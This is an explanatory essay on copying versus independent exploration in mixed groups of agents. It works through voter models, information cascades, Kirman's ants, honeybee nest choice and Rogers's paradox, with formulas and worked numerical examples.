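# Imitators in mixed groups: how copying other agents affects the speed and stability of collective performance

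## What it means to copy in a mixed group

Social learning is learning from what other agents do, how it turns out for them, or what they know. Biologists study it in animals, economists in markets, and computer scientists in groups of software agents. Many such groups are mixed, meaning that some members work things out for themselves and the rest copy. Copying takes little effort and is often quick, but some member has to find something worth copying. The question is when a mixed group reaches good outcomes faster than independent agents would, and when it settles on a poor choice, oscillates or stops adapting.

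In a simple example, ten agents repeatedly choose between two options, A and B. Each choice earns either 10 points or nothing. A earns points 60% of the time and B 70%, so A averages 6 points a round and B averages 7. None of the agents knows these figures. Four of them try both options and keep a tally of the results. The other six copy a choice they have seen another agent make.

The four who keep tallies are explorers. An explorer chooses using only its own trials or private evidence. The other six are imitators, which choose by copying the observed behaviour of one or more other agents. Many real agents do both, so Tump, Deffner and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, give every simulated agent a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it follows others rather than its own experience. An agent at 0 is a pure explorer and an agent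 at 1 is a pure imitator.

### Whom to copy

Suppose that in the last round seven agents chose A and three chose B. What an imitator does next depends on its copying rule.

Under random copying, the imitator copies whichever agent it happens to observe, regardless of that agent's results. If it draws one of the ten choices from the last round, it picks A with probability 0.7. Physicists call the case in which everybody copies at random the voter model. Redner (2018) explains in *Reality Inspired Voter Models* that such a group always ends in unanimity, and that the chance it ends on a given option equals that option's starting share. Here the group would have a 30% chance of ending on B, although B is better. With N agents and a starting share ρ, the average time to unanimity is roughly −N[(1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + ρ ln ρ] rounds if each agent reconsiders once a round on average. For ten agents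 and a share of 0.3, that is about six rounds.

Redner shows that an agent's influence on the final outcome is inversely proportional to its readiness to switch, so agents who seldom copy have outsized influence. If nine ordinary random copiers start on A and one starts on B, B wins 10% of the time. If the lone agent on B is instead a tenth as ready to switch as the others, it counts for ten of them, and B wins with probability 10/19, or about 53%. This is one reason a few explorers can steer many imitators. Their influence helps the group only if they have evidence for their choice, since a merely stubborn agent has just as much influence.

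Under majority copying, the imitator makes the choice that most observed agents have made. If 70% of them chose A, an imitator following the strictest version always picks A. Tump and colleagues use a softer rule, in which the probability of copying an option is proportional to the number of agents who chose it, raised to a power θ. With θ = 1, copying is random and the imitator picks A with probability 0.7. The probability rises to 0.78 with θ = 1.5 and 0.99 with θ = 5. Some researchers call a rule "conformist" only if it exaggerates the majority, as this one does when θ is above 1. Under the definition in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, a 70% majority must attract a newcomer more than 70% of the time.

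Majority copying works very well if each observed agent is more likely to be right than wrong and the agents have decided independently. Copying reduces this independence. If six of the seven agents that chose A did so by copying the seventh, all seven choices rest on one agent's evidence, and an observer who only counts choices cannot tell.

Payoff-based copying means copying an agent because its observed results are better. This makes copying depend on the quality of the options, but results are noisy. Suppose an imitator watches one agent on A and one on B for a single round and copies whichever got paid. Only B pays in 28% of rounds, only A pays in 18%, and the rest are ties. So when the results differ, the imitator copies the worse option about two times in five. Longer observation helps. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* reports that, in similar simulations, copying the successful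 does well where uncertainty is low and fails where it is high, and that majority copying can soften the failure.

### What the copier can see

An imitator might see only a neighbour's action, such as choosing B. It might also see the result, such as whether B paid out. Or it might see the neighbour's reason for choosing B, such as a tally of 14 payouts in 20 tries of B against 12 in 20 of A. Random copying and majority copying need only actions, while payoff-based copying needs results. An imitator that sees only the action can't tell whether the neighbour tested B at length, chose it on a whim or copied another agent.

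This matters when agents choose one after another, each with a private clue about which option is better. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of this situation. If later agents can see the earlier clues, evidence accumulates and the group ends on the right option. If they can see only the earlier choices, evidence soon stops accumulating because of an information cascade, in which each agent rationally ignores its private evidence and follows its predecessors. Everyone ends up behaving alike in both versions, but hidden clues lead to herding, where many agents make the same choice because they respond to one another's choices, and the herd is often wrong.

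Letting every agent see the full record does not always solve the problem either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) give a simple counterexample in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Agents try each option once, and the better option happens to pay nothing while the worse one pays. Every later agent sees the full record and picks the option with the higher average. The average for the better option stays at zero because no agent has a private reason to try it again, and the average for the worse option never falls that far. With the payout rates of A and B, a group that starts by trying each option once has an 18% chance of getting stuck like this.

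Other people's actions can still be useful when the reasons behind them are public. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) found that people who could already see all of a group's evidence made better guesses when they could also see one another's. They relied on those guesses mostly when the evidence was nearly balanced and hard to add up. A likely explanation is that the other members had done some of the adding up.

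An imitator can copy only another agent's action, or it can revise its own beliefs based on what the other agent seems to think. In the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026), copying a wrong action led to one bad round, while adopting a wrong belief did more harm because it also affected later choices.

### How to tell whether a group is doing well

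"Good performance" covers at least five things, and a group can have some of them without the others.

| Measure | What to record for the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Time to reach a good choice | The first round in which, say, nine of the ten choose B |
| Average payoff along the way | Points per agent per round from the start, with the cost of testing taken off |
| Probability of settling on a bad choice | The share of repeated runs in which the group ends on A |
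| Persistence or oscillation | Whether the numbers on A and B hold steady after the group settles |
| Recovery | The rounds the group needs to switch if A becomes the better option |

Volatility is how much the number of agents choosing each option changes from round to round. A group whose members all switch to B and then all switch back to A has high volatility, even if its average over many rounds looks acceptable.

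The most common conflict is between reaching a good choice quickly and recovering when the better option changes. Tump and colleagues illustrate it with five simulated agents and two options whose ranking flips halfway through. Without copying, only some of the agents learned which option was better. With weak majority copying, all five found the better option and switched when the ranking flipped. With strong majority copying, the group reached the better option quickly and would have looked successful in a test that ended before the flip, but it stayed with the same option afterward because the agents kept copying one another.

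People show a similar weakness. In *Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023), people in three-person groups chose between two buttons, and the experiment rewarded members of some groups for siding with the majority. When the better button changed, those groups were the slowest to adapt, and forty rounds later they were still right only about half the time. They had done better than the other groups before the change, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that conformity can hurt a group's performance than that it can help.

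### Who pays for exploration

An explorer spends rounds on an option that may turn out worse, or puts effort into keeping a tally, and imitators can then use what it found. The information externality is the benefit an explorer gives others, without compensation, by revealing something new.

Suppose that an agent loses 20 points by testing B properly, and that the finding is worth 15 points on average to each agent who learns of it. An agent that cares only about its own score will not run the test, since it would lose 20 points to gain 15. But if all ten agents learn the result, the group gains 150 points for the 20 lost. If the test used up only 10 points, it would be worthwhile even for a single agent, but each of the ten would still prefer that another agent ran it.

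This is why the best mixture for a group can differ from the mixture that individual incentives produce. Ten explorers who ignore one another repeat the same tests, while ten imitators have nothing to copy. The best number of explorers lies somewhere in between, and agents acting in their own interest have no particular tendency to reach it. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, trace this tension to a 1988 model by Rogers. They also observe it in agents built on large language models, where copying helped the agent that copied but narrowed the group's search.

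The shortfall can be large. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, analyse two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that may be worthless. When both can see all results, the pair makes exactly as many failed attempts before giving up as one player would have made alone, even though each discovery now benefits two players. If the players can see each other's choices but not the results, they explore more. A partner who keeps trying the risky option may have succeeded, so the observer stays hopeful for longer. In equilibria where neither player randomises, the pair then explores at least as much as would be best for both together, and sometimes up to twice as much. Individual incentives can therefore lead to too little exploration or too much, depending on what the agents can see.

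Too little exploration is still the more common worry. In *Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation*, Mann, Bailey and Codling (2024) model animals that steer by combining their own noisy sense of direction with their neighbours' headings. In groups of ten, members that each maximized their own accuracy always gave their own sense of direction less weight than would have been best for the group, and the whole group navigated worse. Each animal gains by relying on its neighbours, but its own heading then gives them less new information. *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms* uses the term "information parasitism" for situations in which it pays to explore less than the rest of the group.

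### When the payoff depends on the crowd

So far B has paid the same however many agents choose it. Many situations are not like that.

In a coordination game, an action earns a higher reward when more of the others take it. The majority bonus that Abofol and colleagues used had this effect, and it made even a unanimous wrong choice stable, because any member who switched alone would lose points.

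In an anti-coordination game, an action's payoff falls as more of the other agents take it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that crowding can lower the payoff so much that a long run of agents taking an action gives the next agent a reason to refuse it.

### Why long runs can reverse a short-run answer

The ten agents can be run as a group in two ways. In the fast version, almost everyone copies. The group is evenly split between A and B for 5 rounds, then settles on B in 80% of runs and on A in the other 20%. In the slow version, most agents explore. The group stays split for 40 rounds, then settles on B every time.

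While a group is split, it averages 6.5 points per agent per round. After settling, the fast version averages 6.8 points across runs and the slow version earns 7. The fast version has the higher total through round 92, then falls behind by a growing margin. A researcher who measured correctly would therefore recommend copying after 50 rounds but exploring after 500.

A similar trade-off appears in problems with more than two options. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many of the methods that improve a team's final answer work by keeping different candidate solutions in play for longer, which also makes the team finish later. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) describes a similar, influential result by Lazer and Friedman, in which networks that spread solutions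 efficiently did better in the short run and worse in the long run.

The length of a run can reverse the answer in other ways too. Conditions have more chances to change in a longer run, so recovery matters more. Random copying also has more time to spread one choice through the group, so a group that looks healthily divided after three rounds may be unanimous after ten, for reasons unrelated to quality.

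Copying is not always a disadvantage in long runs, however. If some agents keep testing both options whatever the others do, they will sooner or later learn that B is better, and the imitators can then follow them in switching to B. This exploration has to continue after the group has settled, because if agents explore only until a consensus forms, nobody will notice when the consensus is wrong.

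## Ants and bees: copying with and without independent inspection

Some groups settle on one choice but later switch to another. Around 1990, entomologists gave ants access to two identical food sources that never ran out. Most of the ants gathered at one source for a while, then occasionally switched to the other (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020, *Schrödinger's ants*). Biologists have reported this kind of crowding in several ant species, according to *The trail less traveled*.

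The sources were equally good, so a difference in quality could not explain why the ants crowded at one of them. In *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993), the economist Alan Kirman showed that random copying and an occasional independent change of mind are enough to produce both the crowding and the switches between sources.

### Kirman's ants

Kirman's model has N ants, of which k feed at source A and N − k at source B. At each step, one ant chosen at random may change source. It switches on its own with probability ε. It may also meet another ant at random, and if that ant feeds at the other source, it converts the first ant with probability 1 − δ. The copier sees only where the other ant feeds and learns nothing about the food. The chances that A gains or loses an ant are:

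P(k → k + 1) = [(N − k)/N] × [ε + (1 − δ) k/(N − 1)]

P(k → k − 1) = [k/N] × [ε + (1 − δ)(N − k)/(N − 1)]

In each line, the first bracket is the chance of picking an ant that could make the move, and the second is the chance that it does.

To find the long-run distribution, let π(k) be the share of time that the colony spends with k ants at A. The number changes by at most one ant per step, so over a long run the colony must go from k to k + 1 as often as it goes back. This means that π(k) P(k → k + 1) = π(k + 1) P(k + 1 → k). Substituting the two probabilities gives:

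π(k + 1)/π(k) = (N − k)(k + a) / [(k + 1)(N − k − 1 + a)], where a = ε(N − 1)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying these ratios together from k = 0 upward, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives:

π(k) = C(N, k) × B(k + a, N − k + a) / B(a, a)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k ants from N, and B is the beta function. This is a beta-binomial distribution with both parameters equal to a. In a large colony, the share x of ants at A approximately follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to x^(a − 1) (1 − x)^(a − 1).

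The shape of the distribution depends only on a, which measures independent switching relative to copying. When a = 1, the ratio above equals 1 for every k, so every split from 0 to N is equally likely. When a is below 1, the two extremes are the most likely states, so the colony crowds onto one source and occasionally switches to the other. When a is above 1, the even split is the most likely state and the colony stays near it.

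With 100 ants and a conversion probability of 0.7, the threshold a = 1 falls at ε = 0.7/99, or about 0.0071. With ε = 0.002, at least 90 of the ants are at the same source 59% of the time. This falls to 22% at the threshold and to 3% with ε = 0.02. Very little independence is enough to break up the crowd, since even with ε = 0.02, copying causes about 95% of the switches that ants make when the colony is evenly split.

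Copying also does not, on average, push the colony toward either A or B. *Of Ants and Voters* (Barde, 2012) shows that the expected change in A's share, x, at each step is (ε/N)(1 − 2x). Recruitment does not appear in this expression because ants at A convert ants at B as often as the reverse. Only independent switching pulls the colony back toward an even split, while copying adds random swings in both directions.

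This explains a timing result that Moran and colleagues call perhaps surprising. A crowded colony takes around 1/(2ε) rounds to lose its preference, however strongly the ants recruit. A round is N steps, so each ant gets one turn on average. With ε = 0.002, the colony takes 250 rounds. Moving away from an even split is faster and does depend on recruitment, taking about 45 rounds in the same colony of 100. With no independent switching, the model becomes the voter model from the previous section, and the colony eventually sticks to one source forever.

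Group size matters too, because a grows with N if ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.002 and a conversion probability of 0.7, a colony of 100 has a = 0.28 and crowds. The threshold is 351 ants, and a colony of 1,000 has a = 2.9 and tends toward an even split, although each ant follows the same rules. Each conversion shifts the colony's share by only 1/N, so in a large colony the random swings average out and the steady pull toward the middle outweighs them. At 10,000 ants, the share typically differs from one half by only about 7 percentage points.

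Kirman's ants all follow one rule, but *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (2014) derives an equivalent model from a population of two types, independent voters and herders. The independent voters keep the group from getting stuck on one option, as spontaneous switches do among the ants. But an ant that switches spontaneously has not compared the two food sources, so it is an explorer only in the loosest sense.

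### Swings in markets and fishing fleets

Kirman also used the model to explain swings in financial markets, with trading strategies in place of food sources. *Stochastic Behavioral Asset Pricing Models* describes the version for currencies. Fundamentalists expect the exchange rate to return to the value that economic conditions justify, while chartists expect the latest trend to continue. The ant process determines how many traders use each rule.

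Suppose chartists expect the next change to be b times the last one, and fundamentalists do not overreact. The exchange rate is then stable only if fundamentalists make up more than 1 − 1/b of the traders, which is half of them when b = 2. If random recruitment reduces their share below that level, a bubble can form without any news, and it collapses when traders return to fundamentalism. In 2003, Gilli and Winker fitted the model to the dollar-German mark exchange rate, and their estimates fell in the range where traders crowd into one group.

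*Markets, herding and response to external information* (2015) explains that the swings in Kirman's original version fade as traders are added, which is a problem because real markets have many participants. Later versions avoid this by making the chance of switching depend on the number of traders on the other side rather than their fraction. Whether swings are predicted to last in a very large market therefore depends on how many others each trader can respond to.

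*From Ants to Fishing Vessels* (2020) reports that a beta distribution very closely fits how vessels from two cities divided themselves between two fishing zones. The distribution was lopsided, unlike Kirman's, because one of the zones was farther away for each fleet. The fit suggests that the crews were copying one another, but it cannot establish this on its own, because the same distribution also describes competition between two variants of a gene.

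### Scouts that inspect before they dance

Kirman's ants cannot make a mistake, because neither source is better, but a honeybee swarm can choose a poor nest site. When a colony divides, the queen leaves with about two thirds of the workers, and several hundred scouts search for a new nest. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns to the swarm and advertises it with a waggle dance, which lasts longer for better sites. Other bees may follow a dance to its site, but *The neglected bee trees* explains that they dance for the site themselves only if they consider it appropriate.

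List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated this process with 200 scouts and five sites, whose quality scores were 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. In each period, a scout that is not dancing has the following probability of finding site j and starting to dance for it:

p_j = (1 − λ)π_j + λf_j

Here π_j is the chance of finding site j unaided, which is 5% for every site, and f_j is the fraction of scouts already dancing for it. λ ranges from 0 to 1 and determines how much other bees' dances influence where a scout goes.

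The parameter λ controls how much scouts copy each other in choosing where to look. A separate parameter, μ, is the probability that a scout copies another's verdict on a site instead of judging the site itself. A scout that judges the site dances for a number of periods that varies around the site's quality score, while one that mimics another dances for around ten periods, whatever the site is like.

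First, suppose that every scout inspects, so μ = 0. List and colleagues ran each setting 250 times for 300 periods. They counted a clear win when a site had more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up and over 20% of the scouts were dancing. The table shows the results when scouts judged sites fairly reliably. Its last column uses Galla's (2009) simplified version of the model, from *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms*. It is calculated from the equations for a very large swarm, with average dance lengths set equal to the quality scores.

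| Weight on others' dances (λ) | Runs in which the best site had the most dancers | Runs in which the best site won clearly | Best site's average share of dancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 42% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 84% |

Without copying, the best site's share would be only 29%, so copying made the consensus much larger. It had less effect on which site won when there was a clear winner. Across the three settings, the best site won 361 of the 362 runs that ended in a clear win. The scouts mostly remained divided when copying was weak.

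The swarm also usually chose the best site when individual scouts judged quality poorly, because their separate errors largely cancelled out. When List and colleagues raised the error so that a scout's estimate was typically off by a factor of about 2.7, the best site still won clearly in 80% of runs with λ = 0.8. The second-best site won clearly in 2%, and the remaining runs had no clear winner.

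At λ = 1, however, copying makes the process fail. Scouts can find only sites that other bees are advertising, so if the whole swarm starts idle, no bee ever dances.

List and colleagues did not measure speed, but Galla's equations allow a rough estimate. Copying multiplies support for every site at the same rate, so a good site's lead over a slightly worse one depends on the difference in dance length. If dances for the best and second-best sites last 10 and 9 periods on average, the ratio of the best site's dancers to the second-best site's grows by at most 1.1% per period. A two-to-one lead therefore takes at least 62 periods on average, however strongly the bees copy. With λ = 0.2, the ratio levels off at about 1.26 because unaided discoveries keep renewing support for the other sites.

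Strong copying can look worse at first. Galla also simulated 10,000 bees on a grid, each of which could see only its four nearest neighbours. After 100 steps, 27% of the bees were dancing for the best site with weak copying (λ = 0.1), against 24% with strong copying (λ = 0.99). After 1,000 steps the figures were 31% and 52%, and after 10,000 they were 31% and 97%. With strong copying, the bees had first formed large patches that danced for different sites, and these patches took a long time to merge.

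More independence can also speed a group up. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes earlier simulations of nest choice by *Temnothorax* ants, in which a higher chance of accepting a nest independently made decisions faster but less accurate and less cohesive.

### When the scouts stop inspecting

If the scouts also copy verdicts, with λ = 0.8 and μ = 1, none of them judges a site for itself. List and colleagues show a run in which, after a little scattered dancing, support snowballed for the second-worst site. Another site could just as easily have won. The scouts appear to decide quickly and agree strongly, but neither their speed nor their agreement depends on the quality of the sites.

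The swarm can tolerate some mimicking. In Galla's equations, the best site's share of dancers is about 72% when half the dances don't depend on site quality, compared with 84% when every scout inspects. When none of the dances depend on quality, each of the five sites averages 20%. List and colleagues likewise found that the best site won consistently unless independent judgment became too rare. Across about 160,000 combinations of λ and μ, Galla found that the best site's lead was largest when scouts relied heavily on one another's dances but judged the sites themselves.

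Larger swarms help as well. With little copying and almost no inspection (λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.95), the best site had the most dancers more often in simulated swarms of 2,500 than in swarms of 400. Chance fluctuations shrink as a group grows, as they do in Kirman's model. Independent switching then keeps a large colony of Kirman's ants near an even split, whereas even a few inspections keep the best site ahead in a large swarm.

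### What real swarms do

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested real swarms on Appledore Island, Maine, which is nearly treeless and so offers bees few natural nest sites. They gave each of five swarms a choice of five nest boxes, one with a 40-litre cavity and four with 15-litre cavities, which earlier trials had shown to be acceptable but less attractive. Four of the five swarms chose the best box. If swarms chose at random, the chance of at least four choosing it would be less than 1%.

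In the first trial, the swarm chose the good box even though scouts had found all four mediocre boxes before it, one of them nearly four hours earlier. Support for mediocre boxes usually built up slowly, which kept these boxes as a fallback while scouts continued searching.

Seeley and Buhrman filmed the dances of two swarms. A dance for the better of two boxes contained about 35 to 38 waggle runs on average, compared with 13 or 14 for the mediocre box. The bees danced roughly twice as long for the better box and produced waggle runs at a higher rate. The experimenters swapped the quality of the two boxes partway through, so location cannot explain the difference.

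The one swarm that failed to choose the best box shows that inspecting a site helps the group only if the scouts report what they find. This swarm found all the boxes, but on the second day the scouts visiting the best one hardly danced for it, for reasons Seeley and Buhrman could not explain, and a mediocre box won almost by default.

Five swarms are a small sample, and the gap between the good box and the others was much wider than the gap between 10 and 9 in the simulations. "Good" here means what bees prefer, since Seeley and Buhrman did not yet have data on how well colonies fared in each type of box. The experiment supports the idea that swarms can choose well among unequal sites, but it does not test whether they can detect differences as small as the model predicts.

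Real swarms also use signals that the model of List and colleagues omits. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes how a scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a scout dancing for another. A bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again. The swarm decides when enough scouts support the same site and does not need unanimity.

### Copying where to look and copying a verdict

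Ants and bees can copy about equally often with very different results. In Kirman's colony with ε = 0.02, about 1 in 19 switches at an even split is independent. In the bee model with λ = 0.8, about 1 in 15 new dances comes from an unaided discovery once the swarm has settled. The ants hover around an even split, while 84% of the dancing bees support the best site, because a bee that follows a dance still inspects the site before advertising it.

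Unequal food sources alone would not give Kirman's ants the same advantage. Suppose B is better, and ants that change their minds independently move to B twice as often as to A. Recruitment still cancels out of the average, so two thirds of the ants are at B on average, whether or not they copy. Copying only makes the colony spend more time crowded at one source, sometimes the worse one.

In the bee model, copying raises the best site's share from 29% to 84% because its effects compound. A longer dance attracts more followers, who inspect the site and perform long dances in turn. No individual has to compare sites. Seeley and Buhrman cite evidence that a bee looking for a dance to follow picks one at random, but good sites get more dancing, so a random pick is more likely to lead to a good site. Random copying by individuals therefore works like payoff-based copying for the swarm.

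Inspection also helps the swarm recover when its preferred site gets worse. In one preliminary trial, Seeley and Buhrman waited until a swarm clearly preferred the 40-litre box, then enlarged its entrance, which bees dislike. The number of bees there dropped immediately, and within an hour the swarm took off toward the 15-litre box, which had attracted only one or two scouts all morning. Kirman's ants would eventually leave a source that got worse, but only by chance, and they would be just as likely to go back.

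List and colleagues compare the problem to choosing a restaurant on an unfamiliar street. If everybody picks the one with the most diners, they may all end up in the worst one. If everybody ignores where others eat, an excellent restaurant in a poor location may stay empty. Diners avoid both problems if they follow recommendations but judge the food themselves before recommending the restaurant to others.

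## Copying in a changing environment: Rogers's model and its tests

The bee swarm whose preferred nest box got worse faced a single change. When conditions keep changing, copied behaviour can repeatedly go out of date, so some agents have to keep checking what works.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled this problem in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He showed that the ability to learn from others can evolve by natural selection without making a species' members better off on average. Many scholars had assumed that it must make them better off, and Rogers built his model to test that assumption.

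### The model

Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states, each with its own correct behaviour. In the simplest version, the correct behaviour earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1 point. In each generation, an event resets the environment with probability u, after which both states are equally likely. A behaviour that was correct before a reset therefore earns 0 on average afterward.

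Explorers find out the current state, which lowers their payoff by c. They always get it right, so each of them earns 1 − c. A share p of the agents are imitators, who avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. They see what that agent did but not how well it worked.

To find out what imitators earn, trace a copied behaviour back to the explorer who discovered it. With probability 1 − p, the imitator copied an explorer directly, and the information is one generation old. With probability p(1 − p), it copied an imitator who had copied an explorer, and the information is two generations old. In general, the information is τ generations old with probability p^(τ − 1)(1 − p). It is still current if there has been no reset in that time, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. Adding up all the possible ages gives the imitators' success rate:

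S(p) = Σ p^(τ − 1)(1 − p)(1 − u)^τ = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − u)p]

This is the chance that an imitator's information is current. It is also the imitators' average payoff, because current information earns 1 and outdated information earns 0 on average.

Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who learn in the same way as their parents. The effect would be the same if people switched to whichever learning method had the higher payoff, or if language-model agents were selected by their payoffs.

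### A worked example

Suppose that exploring lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2 and that resets happen in 5% of generations. An explorer's payoff is 0.80 regardless of what the others do, but an imitator's payoff depends on how many others imitate.

| Share of imitators | Average payoff of an imitator | Average payoff of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
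| 50% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 79% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The first few imitators do very well because almost everyone they could copy is an explorer. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. Their advantage disappears when S(p) = 1 − c, which happens at this share:

p = 1 − (1 − c)u / [(1 − u)c]

In the example, this is 78.9%. If the share of imitators rises above that level, explorers earn more and imitators decline, and if it falls below, imitators earn more and spread. The group therefore settles at that share, with an average payoff of 0.80, exactly the same as in a group made up only of explorers.

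The group would do better with fewer imitators. Its average payoff peaks at 0.85 in the example, when the share of imitators is p = (1 − √(u/c))/(1 − u), or about 53%. This mixture does not last, because imitators earn 0.90 while explorers earn 0.80. An agent that switches from exploring to copying gains 0.10 but makes everyone else's copied information slightly older, which is the information externality.

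The extra imitators also slow the group's recovery. After a reset, the share of imitators relying on older information is multiplied by p each generation. That share takes ten generations to fall below 10% when 79% of the group are imitators, and four when 50% are.

A more stable environment does not raise the average payoff either. If resets happen in only 1% of generations, the best mixture would earn 0.92, but selection raises the share of imitators to 96% and the average payoff is again 0.80. If resets happen in 20% of generations or more, copied information goes out of date too quickly for imitators to spread.

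### Why the result is called a paradox

Selection favours copying because it takes little effort, yet the group ends up no better off than if copying were impossible. This seems to conflict with the role of learning from others in human success, so researchers call it Rogers's paradox. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, note that the result isn't inherently paradoxical. They compare it to foraging groups in which some animals find food and others take a share, with explorers as information producers and imitators as information scroungers.

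The tie occurs because an explorer's payoff does not depend on what anyone else does. As long as both types remain, selection continues until imitators earn the same as explorers, so the group's average must equal the explorers' payoff. Making copying easier or more reliable increases the number of imitators but does not change that average.

In the example, however, explorers on their own are always right, while the mixed group is right only about 92% of the time. What the mixed group saves by exploring less exactly offsets its extra mistakes. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that copying had made the group worse.

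The exact tie also depends on agents mixing freely. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 agents on a grid, and in some runs agents copied only their immediate neighbours and placed their offspring next to themselves. Random copying then sometimes raised the average payoff above that of explorers. In other conditions, it spread even though it pushed the average below that level, a worse outcome than Rogers's tie. This is probably because imitators at the edge of a cluster can copy nearby explorers and outcompete them, while those inside the cluster copy one another's outdated behaviour.

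Rogers listed four things that agents in his model cannot do: copy successful agents more often than others, favour beneficial behaviours when imitating, improve what they copy, and choose between copying and exploring based on how good the available information is. Most of the proposed ways around his result add one or more of these abilities.

### Copying first and exploring if that fails

In Rogers's model, each agent is permanently an explorer or an imitator. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy that combines the two. A critical social learner copies first, then explores if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. Honeybee scouts do something similar when they inspect an advertised site before dancing for it.

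The strategy works very well in the example if everyone uses it and checking is free. Every agent ends up with the correct behaviour, so the next generation always has correct behaviour to copy from the last. Half of all resets leave the environment in the same state, so a copied behaviour is wrong only 2.5% of the time. Exploring in those cases lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, or 0.005 on average, so the group's average payoff is 0.995 instead of 0.80. A pure imitator in this group would skip the check and average only 0.95, so selection would not favour it.

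Critical learning avoids the tie because it removes the pure explorers whose payoff fixed the average at 0.80. It works only if agents can tell when a copied behaviour has failed, and if checking takes little from their payoff. Suppose that each check reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1. A group of critical learners would then earn 0.895, but a pure imitator among them would still earn 0.95, so imitators would spread again until they made up about 58% of the group. The average payoff would then be 0.89. Free-riding lowers the average only slightly because the remaining critical learners still explore only when they need to. In this example, the group earns more than pure explorers as long as a check reduces payoff by less than 0.18.

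Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure exploring. Once common, it resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than exploring.

Rendell and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which an agent explores first and copies only if exploring fails. This makes sense only if exploring can fail, which it never does in Rogers's original model. Both orders could raise the average payoff above that of explorers, but in some conditions pure random copying outcompeted both and the paradox remained.

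### Copying selectively

Another possible escape is to choose more carefully whom to copy. Suppose that imitators in the example could always find an agent whose behaviour was correct in the previous generation. They would earn 0.95 no matter how many there were, because only a reset in the current generation could make their information outdated.

The group's average would rise toward 0.95, but explorers would still earn 0.80, so selection would keep removing them. Once the last explorer was gone, the whole group would share one behaviour, and nobody would discover the alternative after the next change. Payoff-based copying lets the group use explorers' findings more efficiently, but it gives nobody a reason to explore. The group needs some other source of new behaviour, such as occasional mistakes or agents who explore even when copying would earn them more.

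Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, tested selective copying in a simulated bargaining game between buyers and sellers, with 1,000 agents in a population. In each round, a random buyer and a random seller each named a price between 0 and 50, and they made a deal if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's asking price. In one comparison, all the buyers were explorers, while half the sellers started as imitators who copied the neighbour with the highest payoff. The average successful offer settled at 27, which is better for the sellers than the even split of 25.

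Jost and Li then compared ten copying rules in 9,000 simulated contests. Copying the neighbour with the highest payoff ranked first, and copying a random member of one's own population ranked seventh. Copying an agent with an above-average number of successful rounds ranked last, which shows that a rule can take others' results into account and still perform badly.

These simulations only partly answer Rogers. The sellers gained at the buyers' expense, since the two sides were dividing a fixed amount. The share of imitators swung widely, from 88% down to 22%, then reached 100% after nearly 170 generations. The price had settled long before then, so the loss of the explorers did no visible harm. The buyers adapted during the game, but there were no outside changes like Rogers's resets, so we can't tell from the results how a population of imitators would have coped with one.

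### Patient agents that also experiment

Explorers in Rogers's model give up some fitness to get information that they use only once. If agents live through many rounds, they can benefit from one successful test for a long time. Squintani and Välimäki (2001), in *Imitation and Experimentation in Changing Contests*, asked whether this gives self-interested agents enough reason to explore.

In their model, agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two actions. An agent that chooses the better action wins a point from one that chooses the worse, but which action is better changes from time to time. If both agents choose the same action, they draw and learn nothing about which is better.

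Agents that care only about their next match never experiment. They keep their current action until they lose, then switch to the action that beat them. This form of payoff-based copying works well if the better action stays the same but fails if it keeps changing. In the long run, almost nobody uses the better action during half of the periods between changes.

The failure happens because successful copying makes the other action extremely rare. Suppose the population is evenly split when A becomes better, and A stays better while each agent plays about 20 matches. Only about two agents in a billion will still be using B. If B then becomes better, the population will need another 20 matches per agent to return to an even split. Conditions have often changed back by then, so most changes have no noticeable effect on the population.

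Patient agents sometimes try the other action after a draw, because a failed experiment hurts them in one match while a successful one helps them in many later matches. Squintani and Välimäki found that if changes are rare enough, almost all agents then choose the better action almost all the time. Their approximation implies that if each agent plays about 10,000 matches between changes, a majority switches within about 140 matches of a change.

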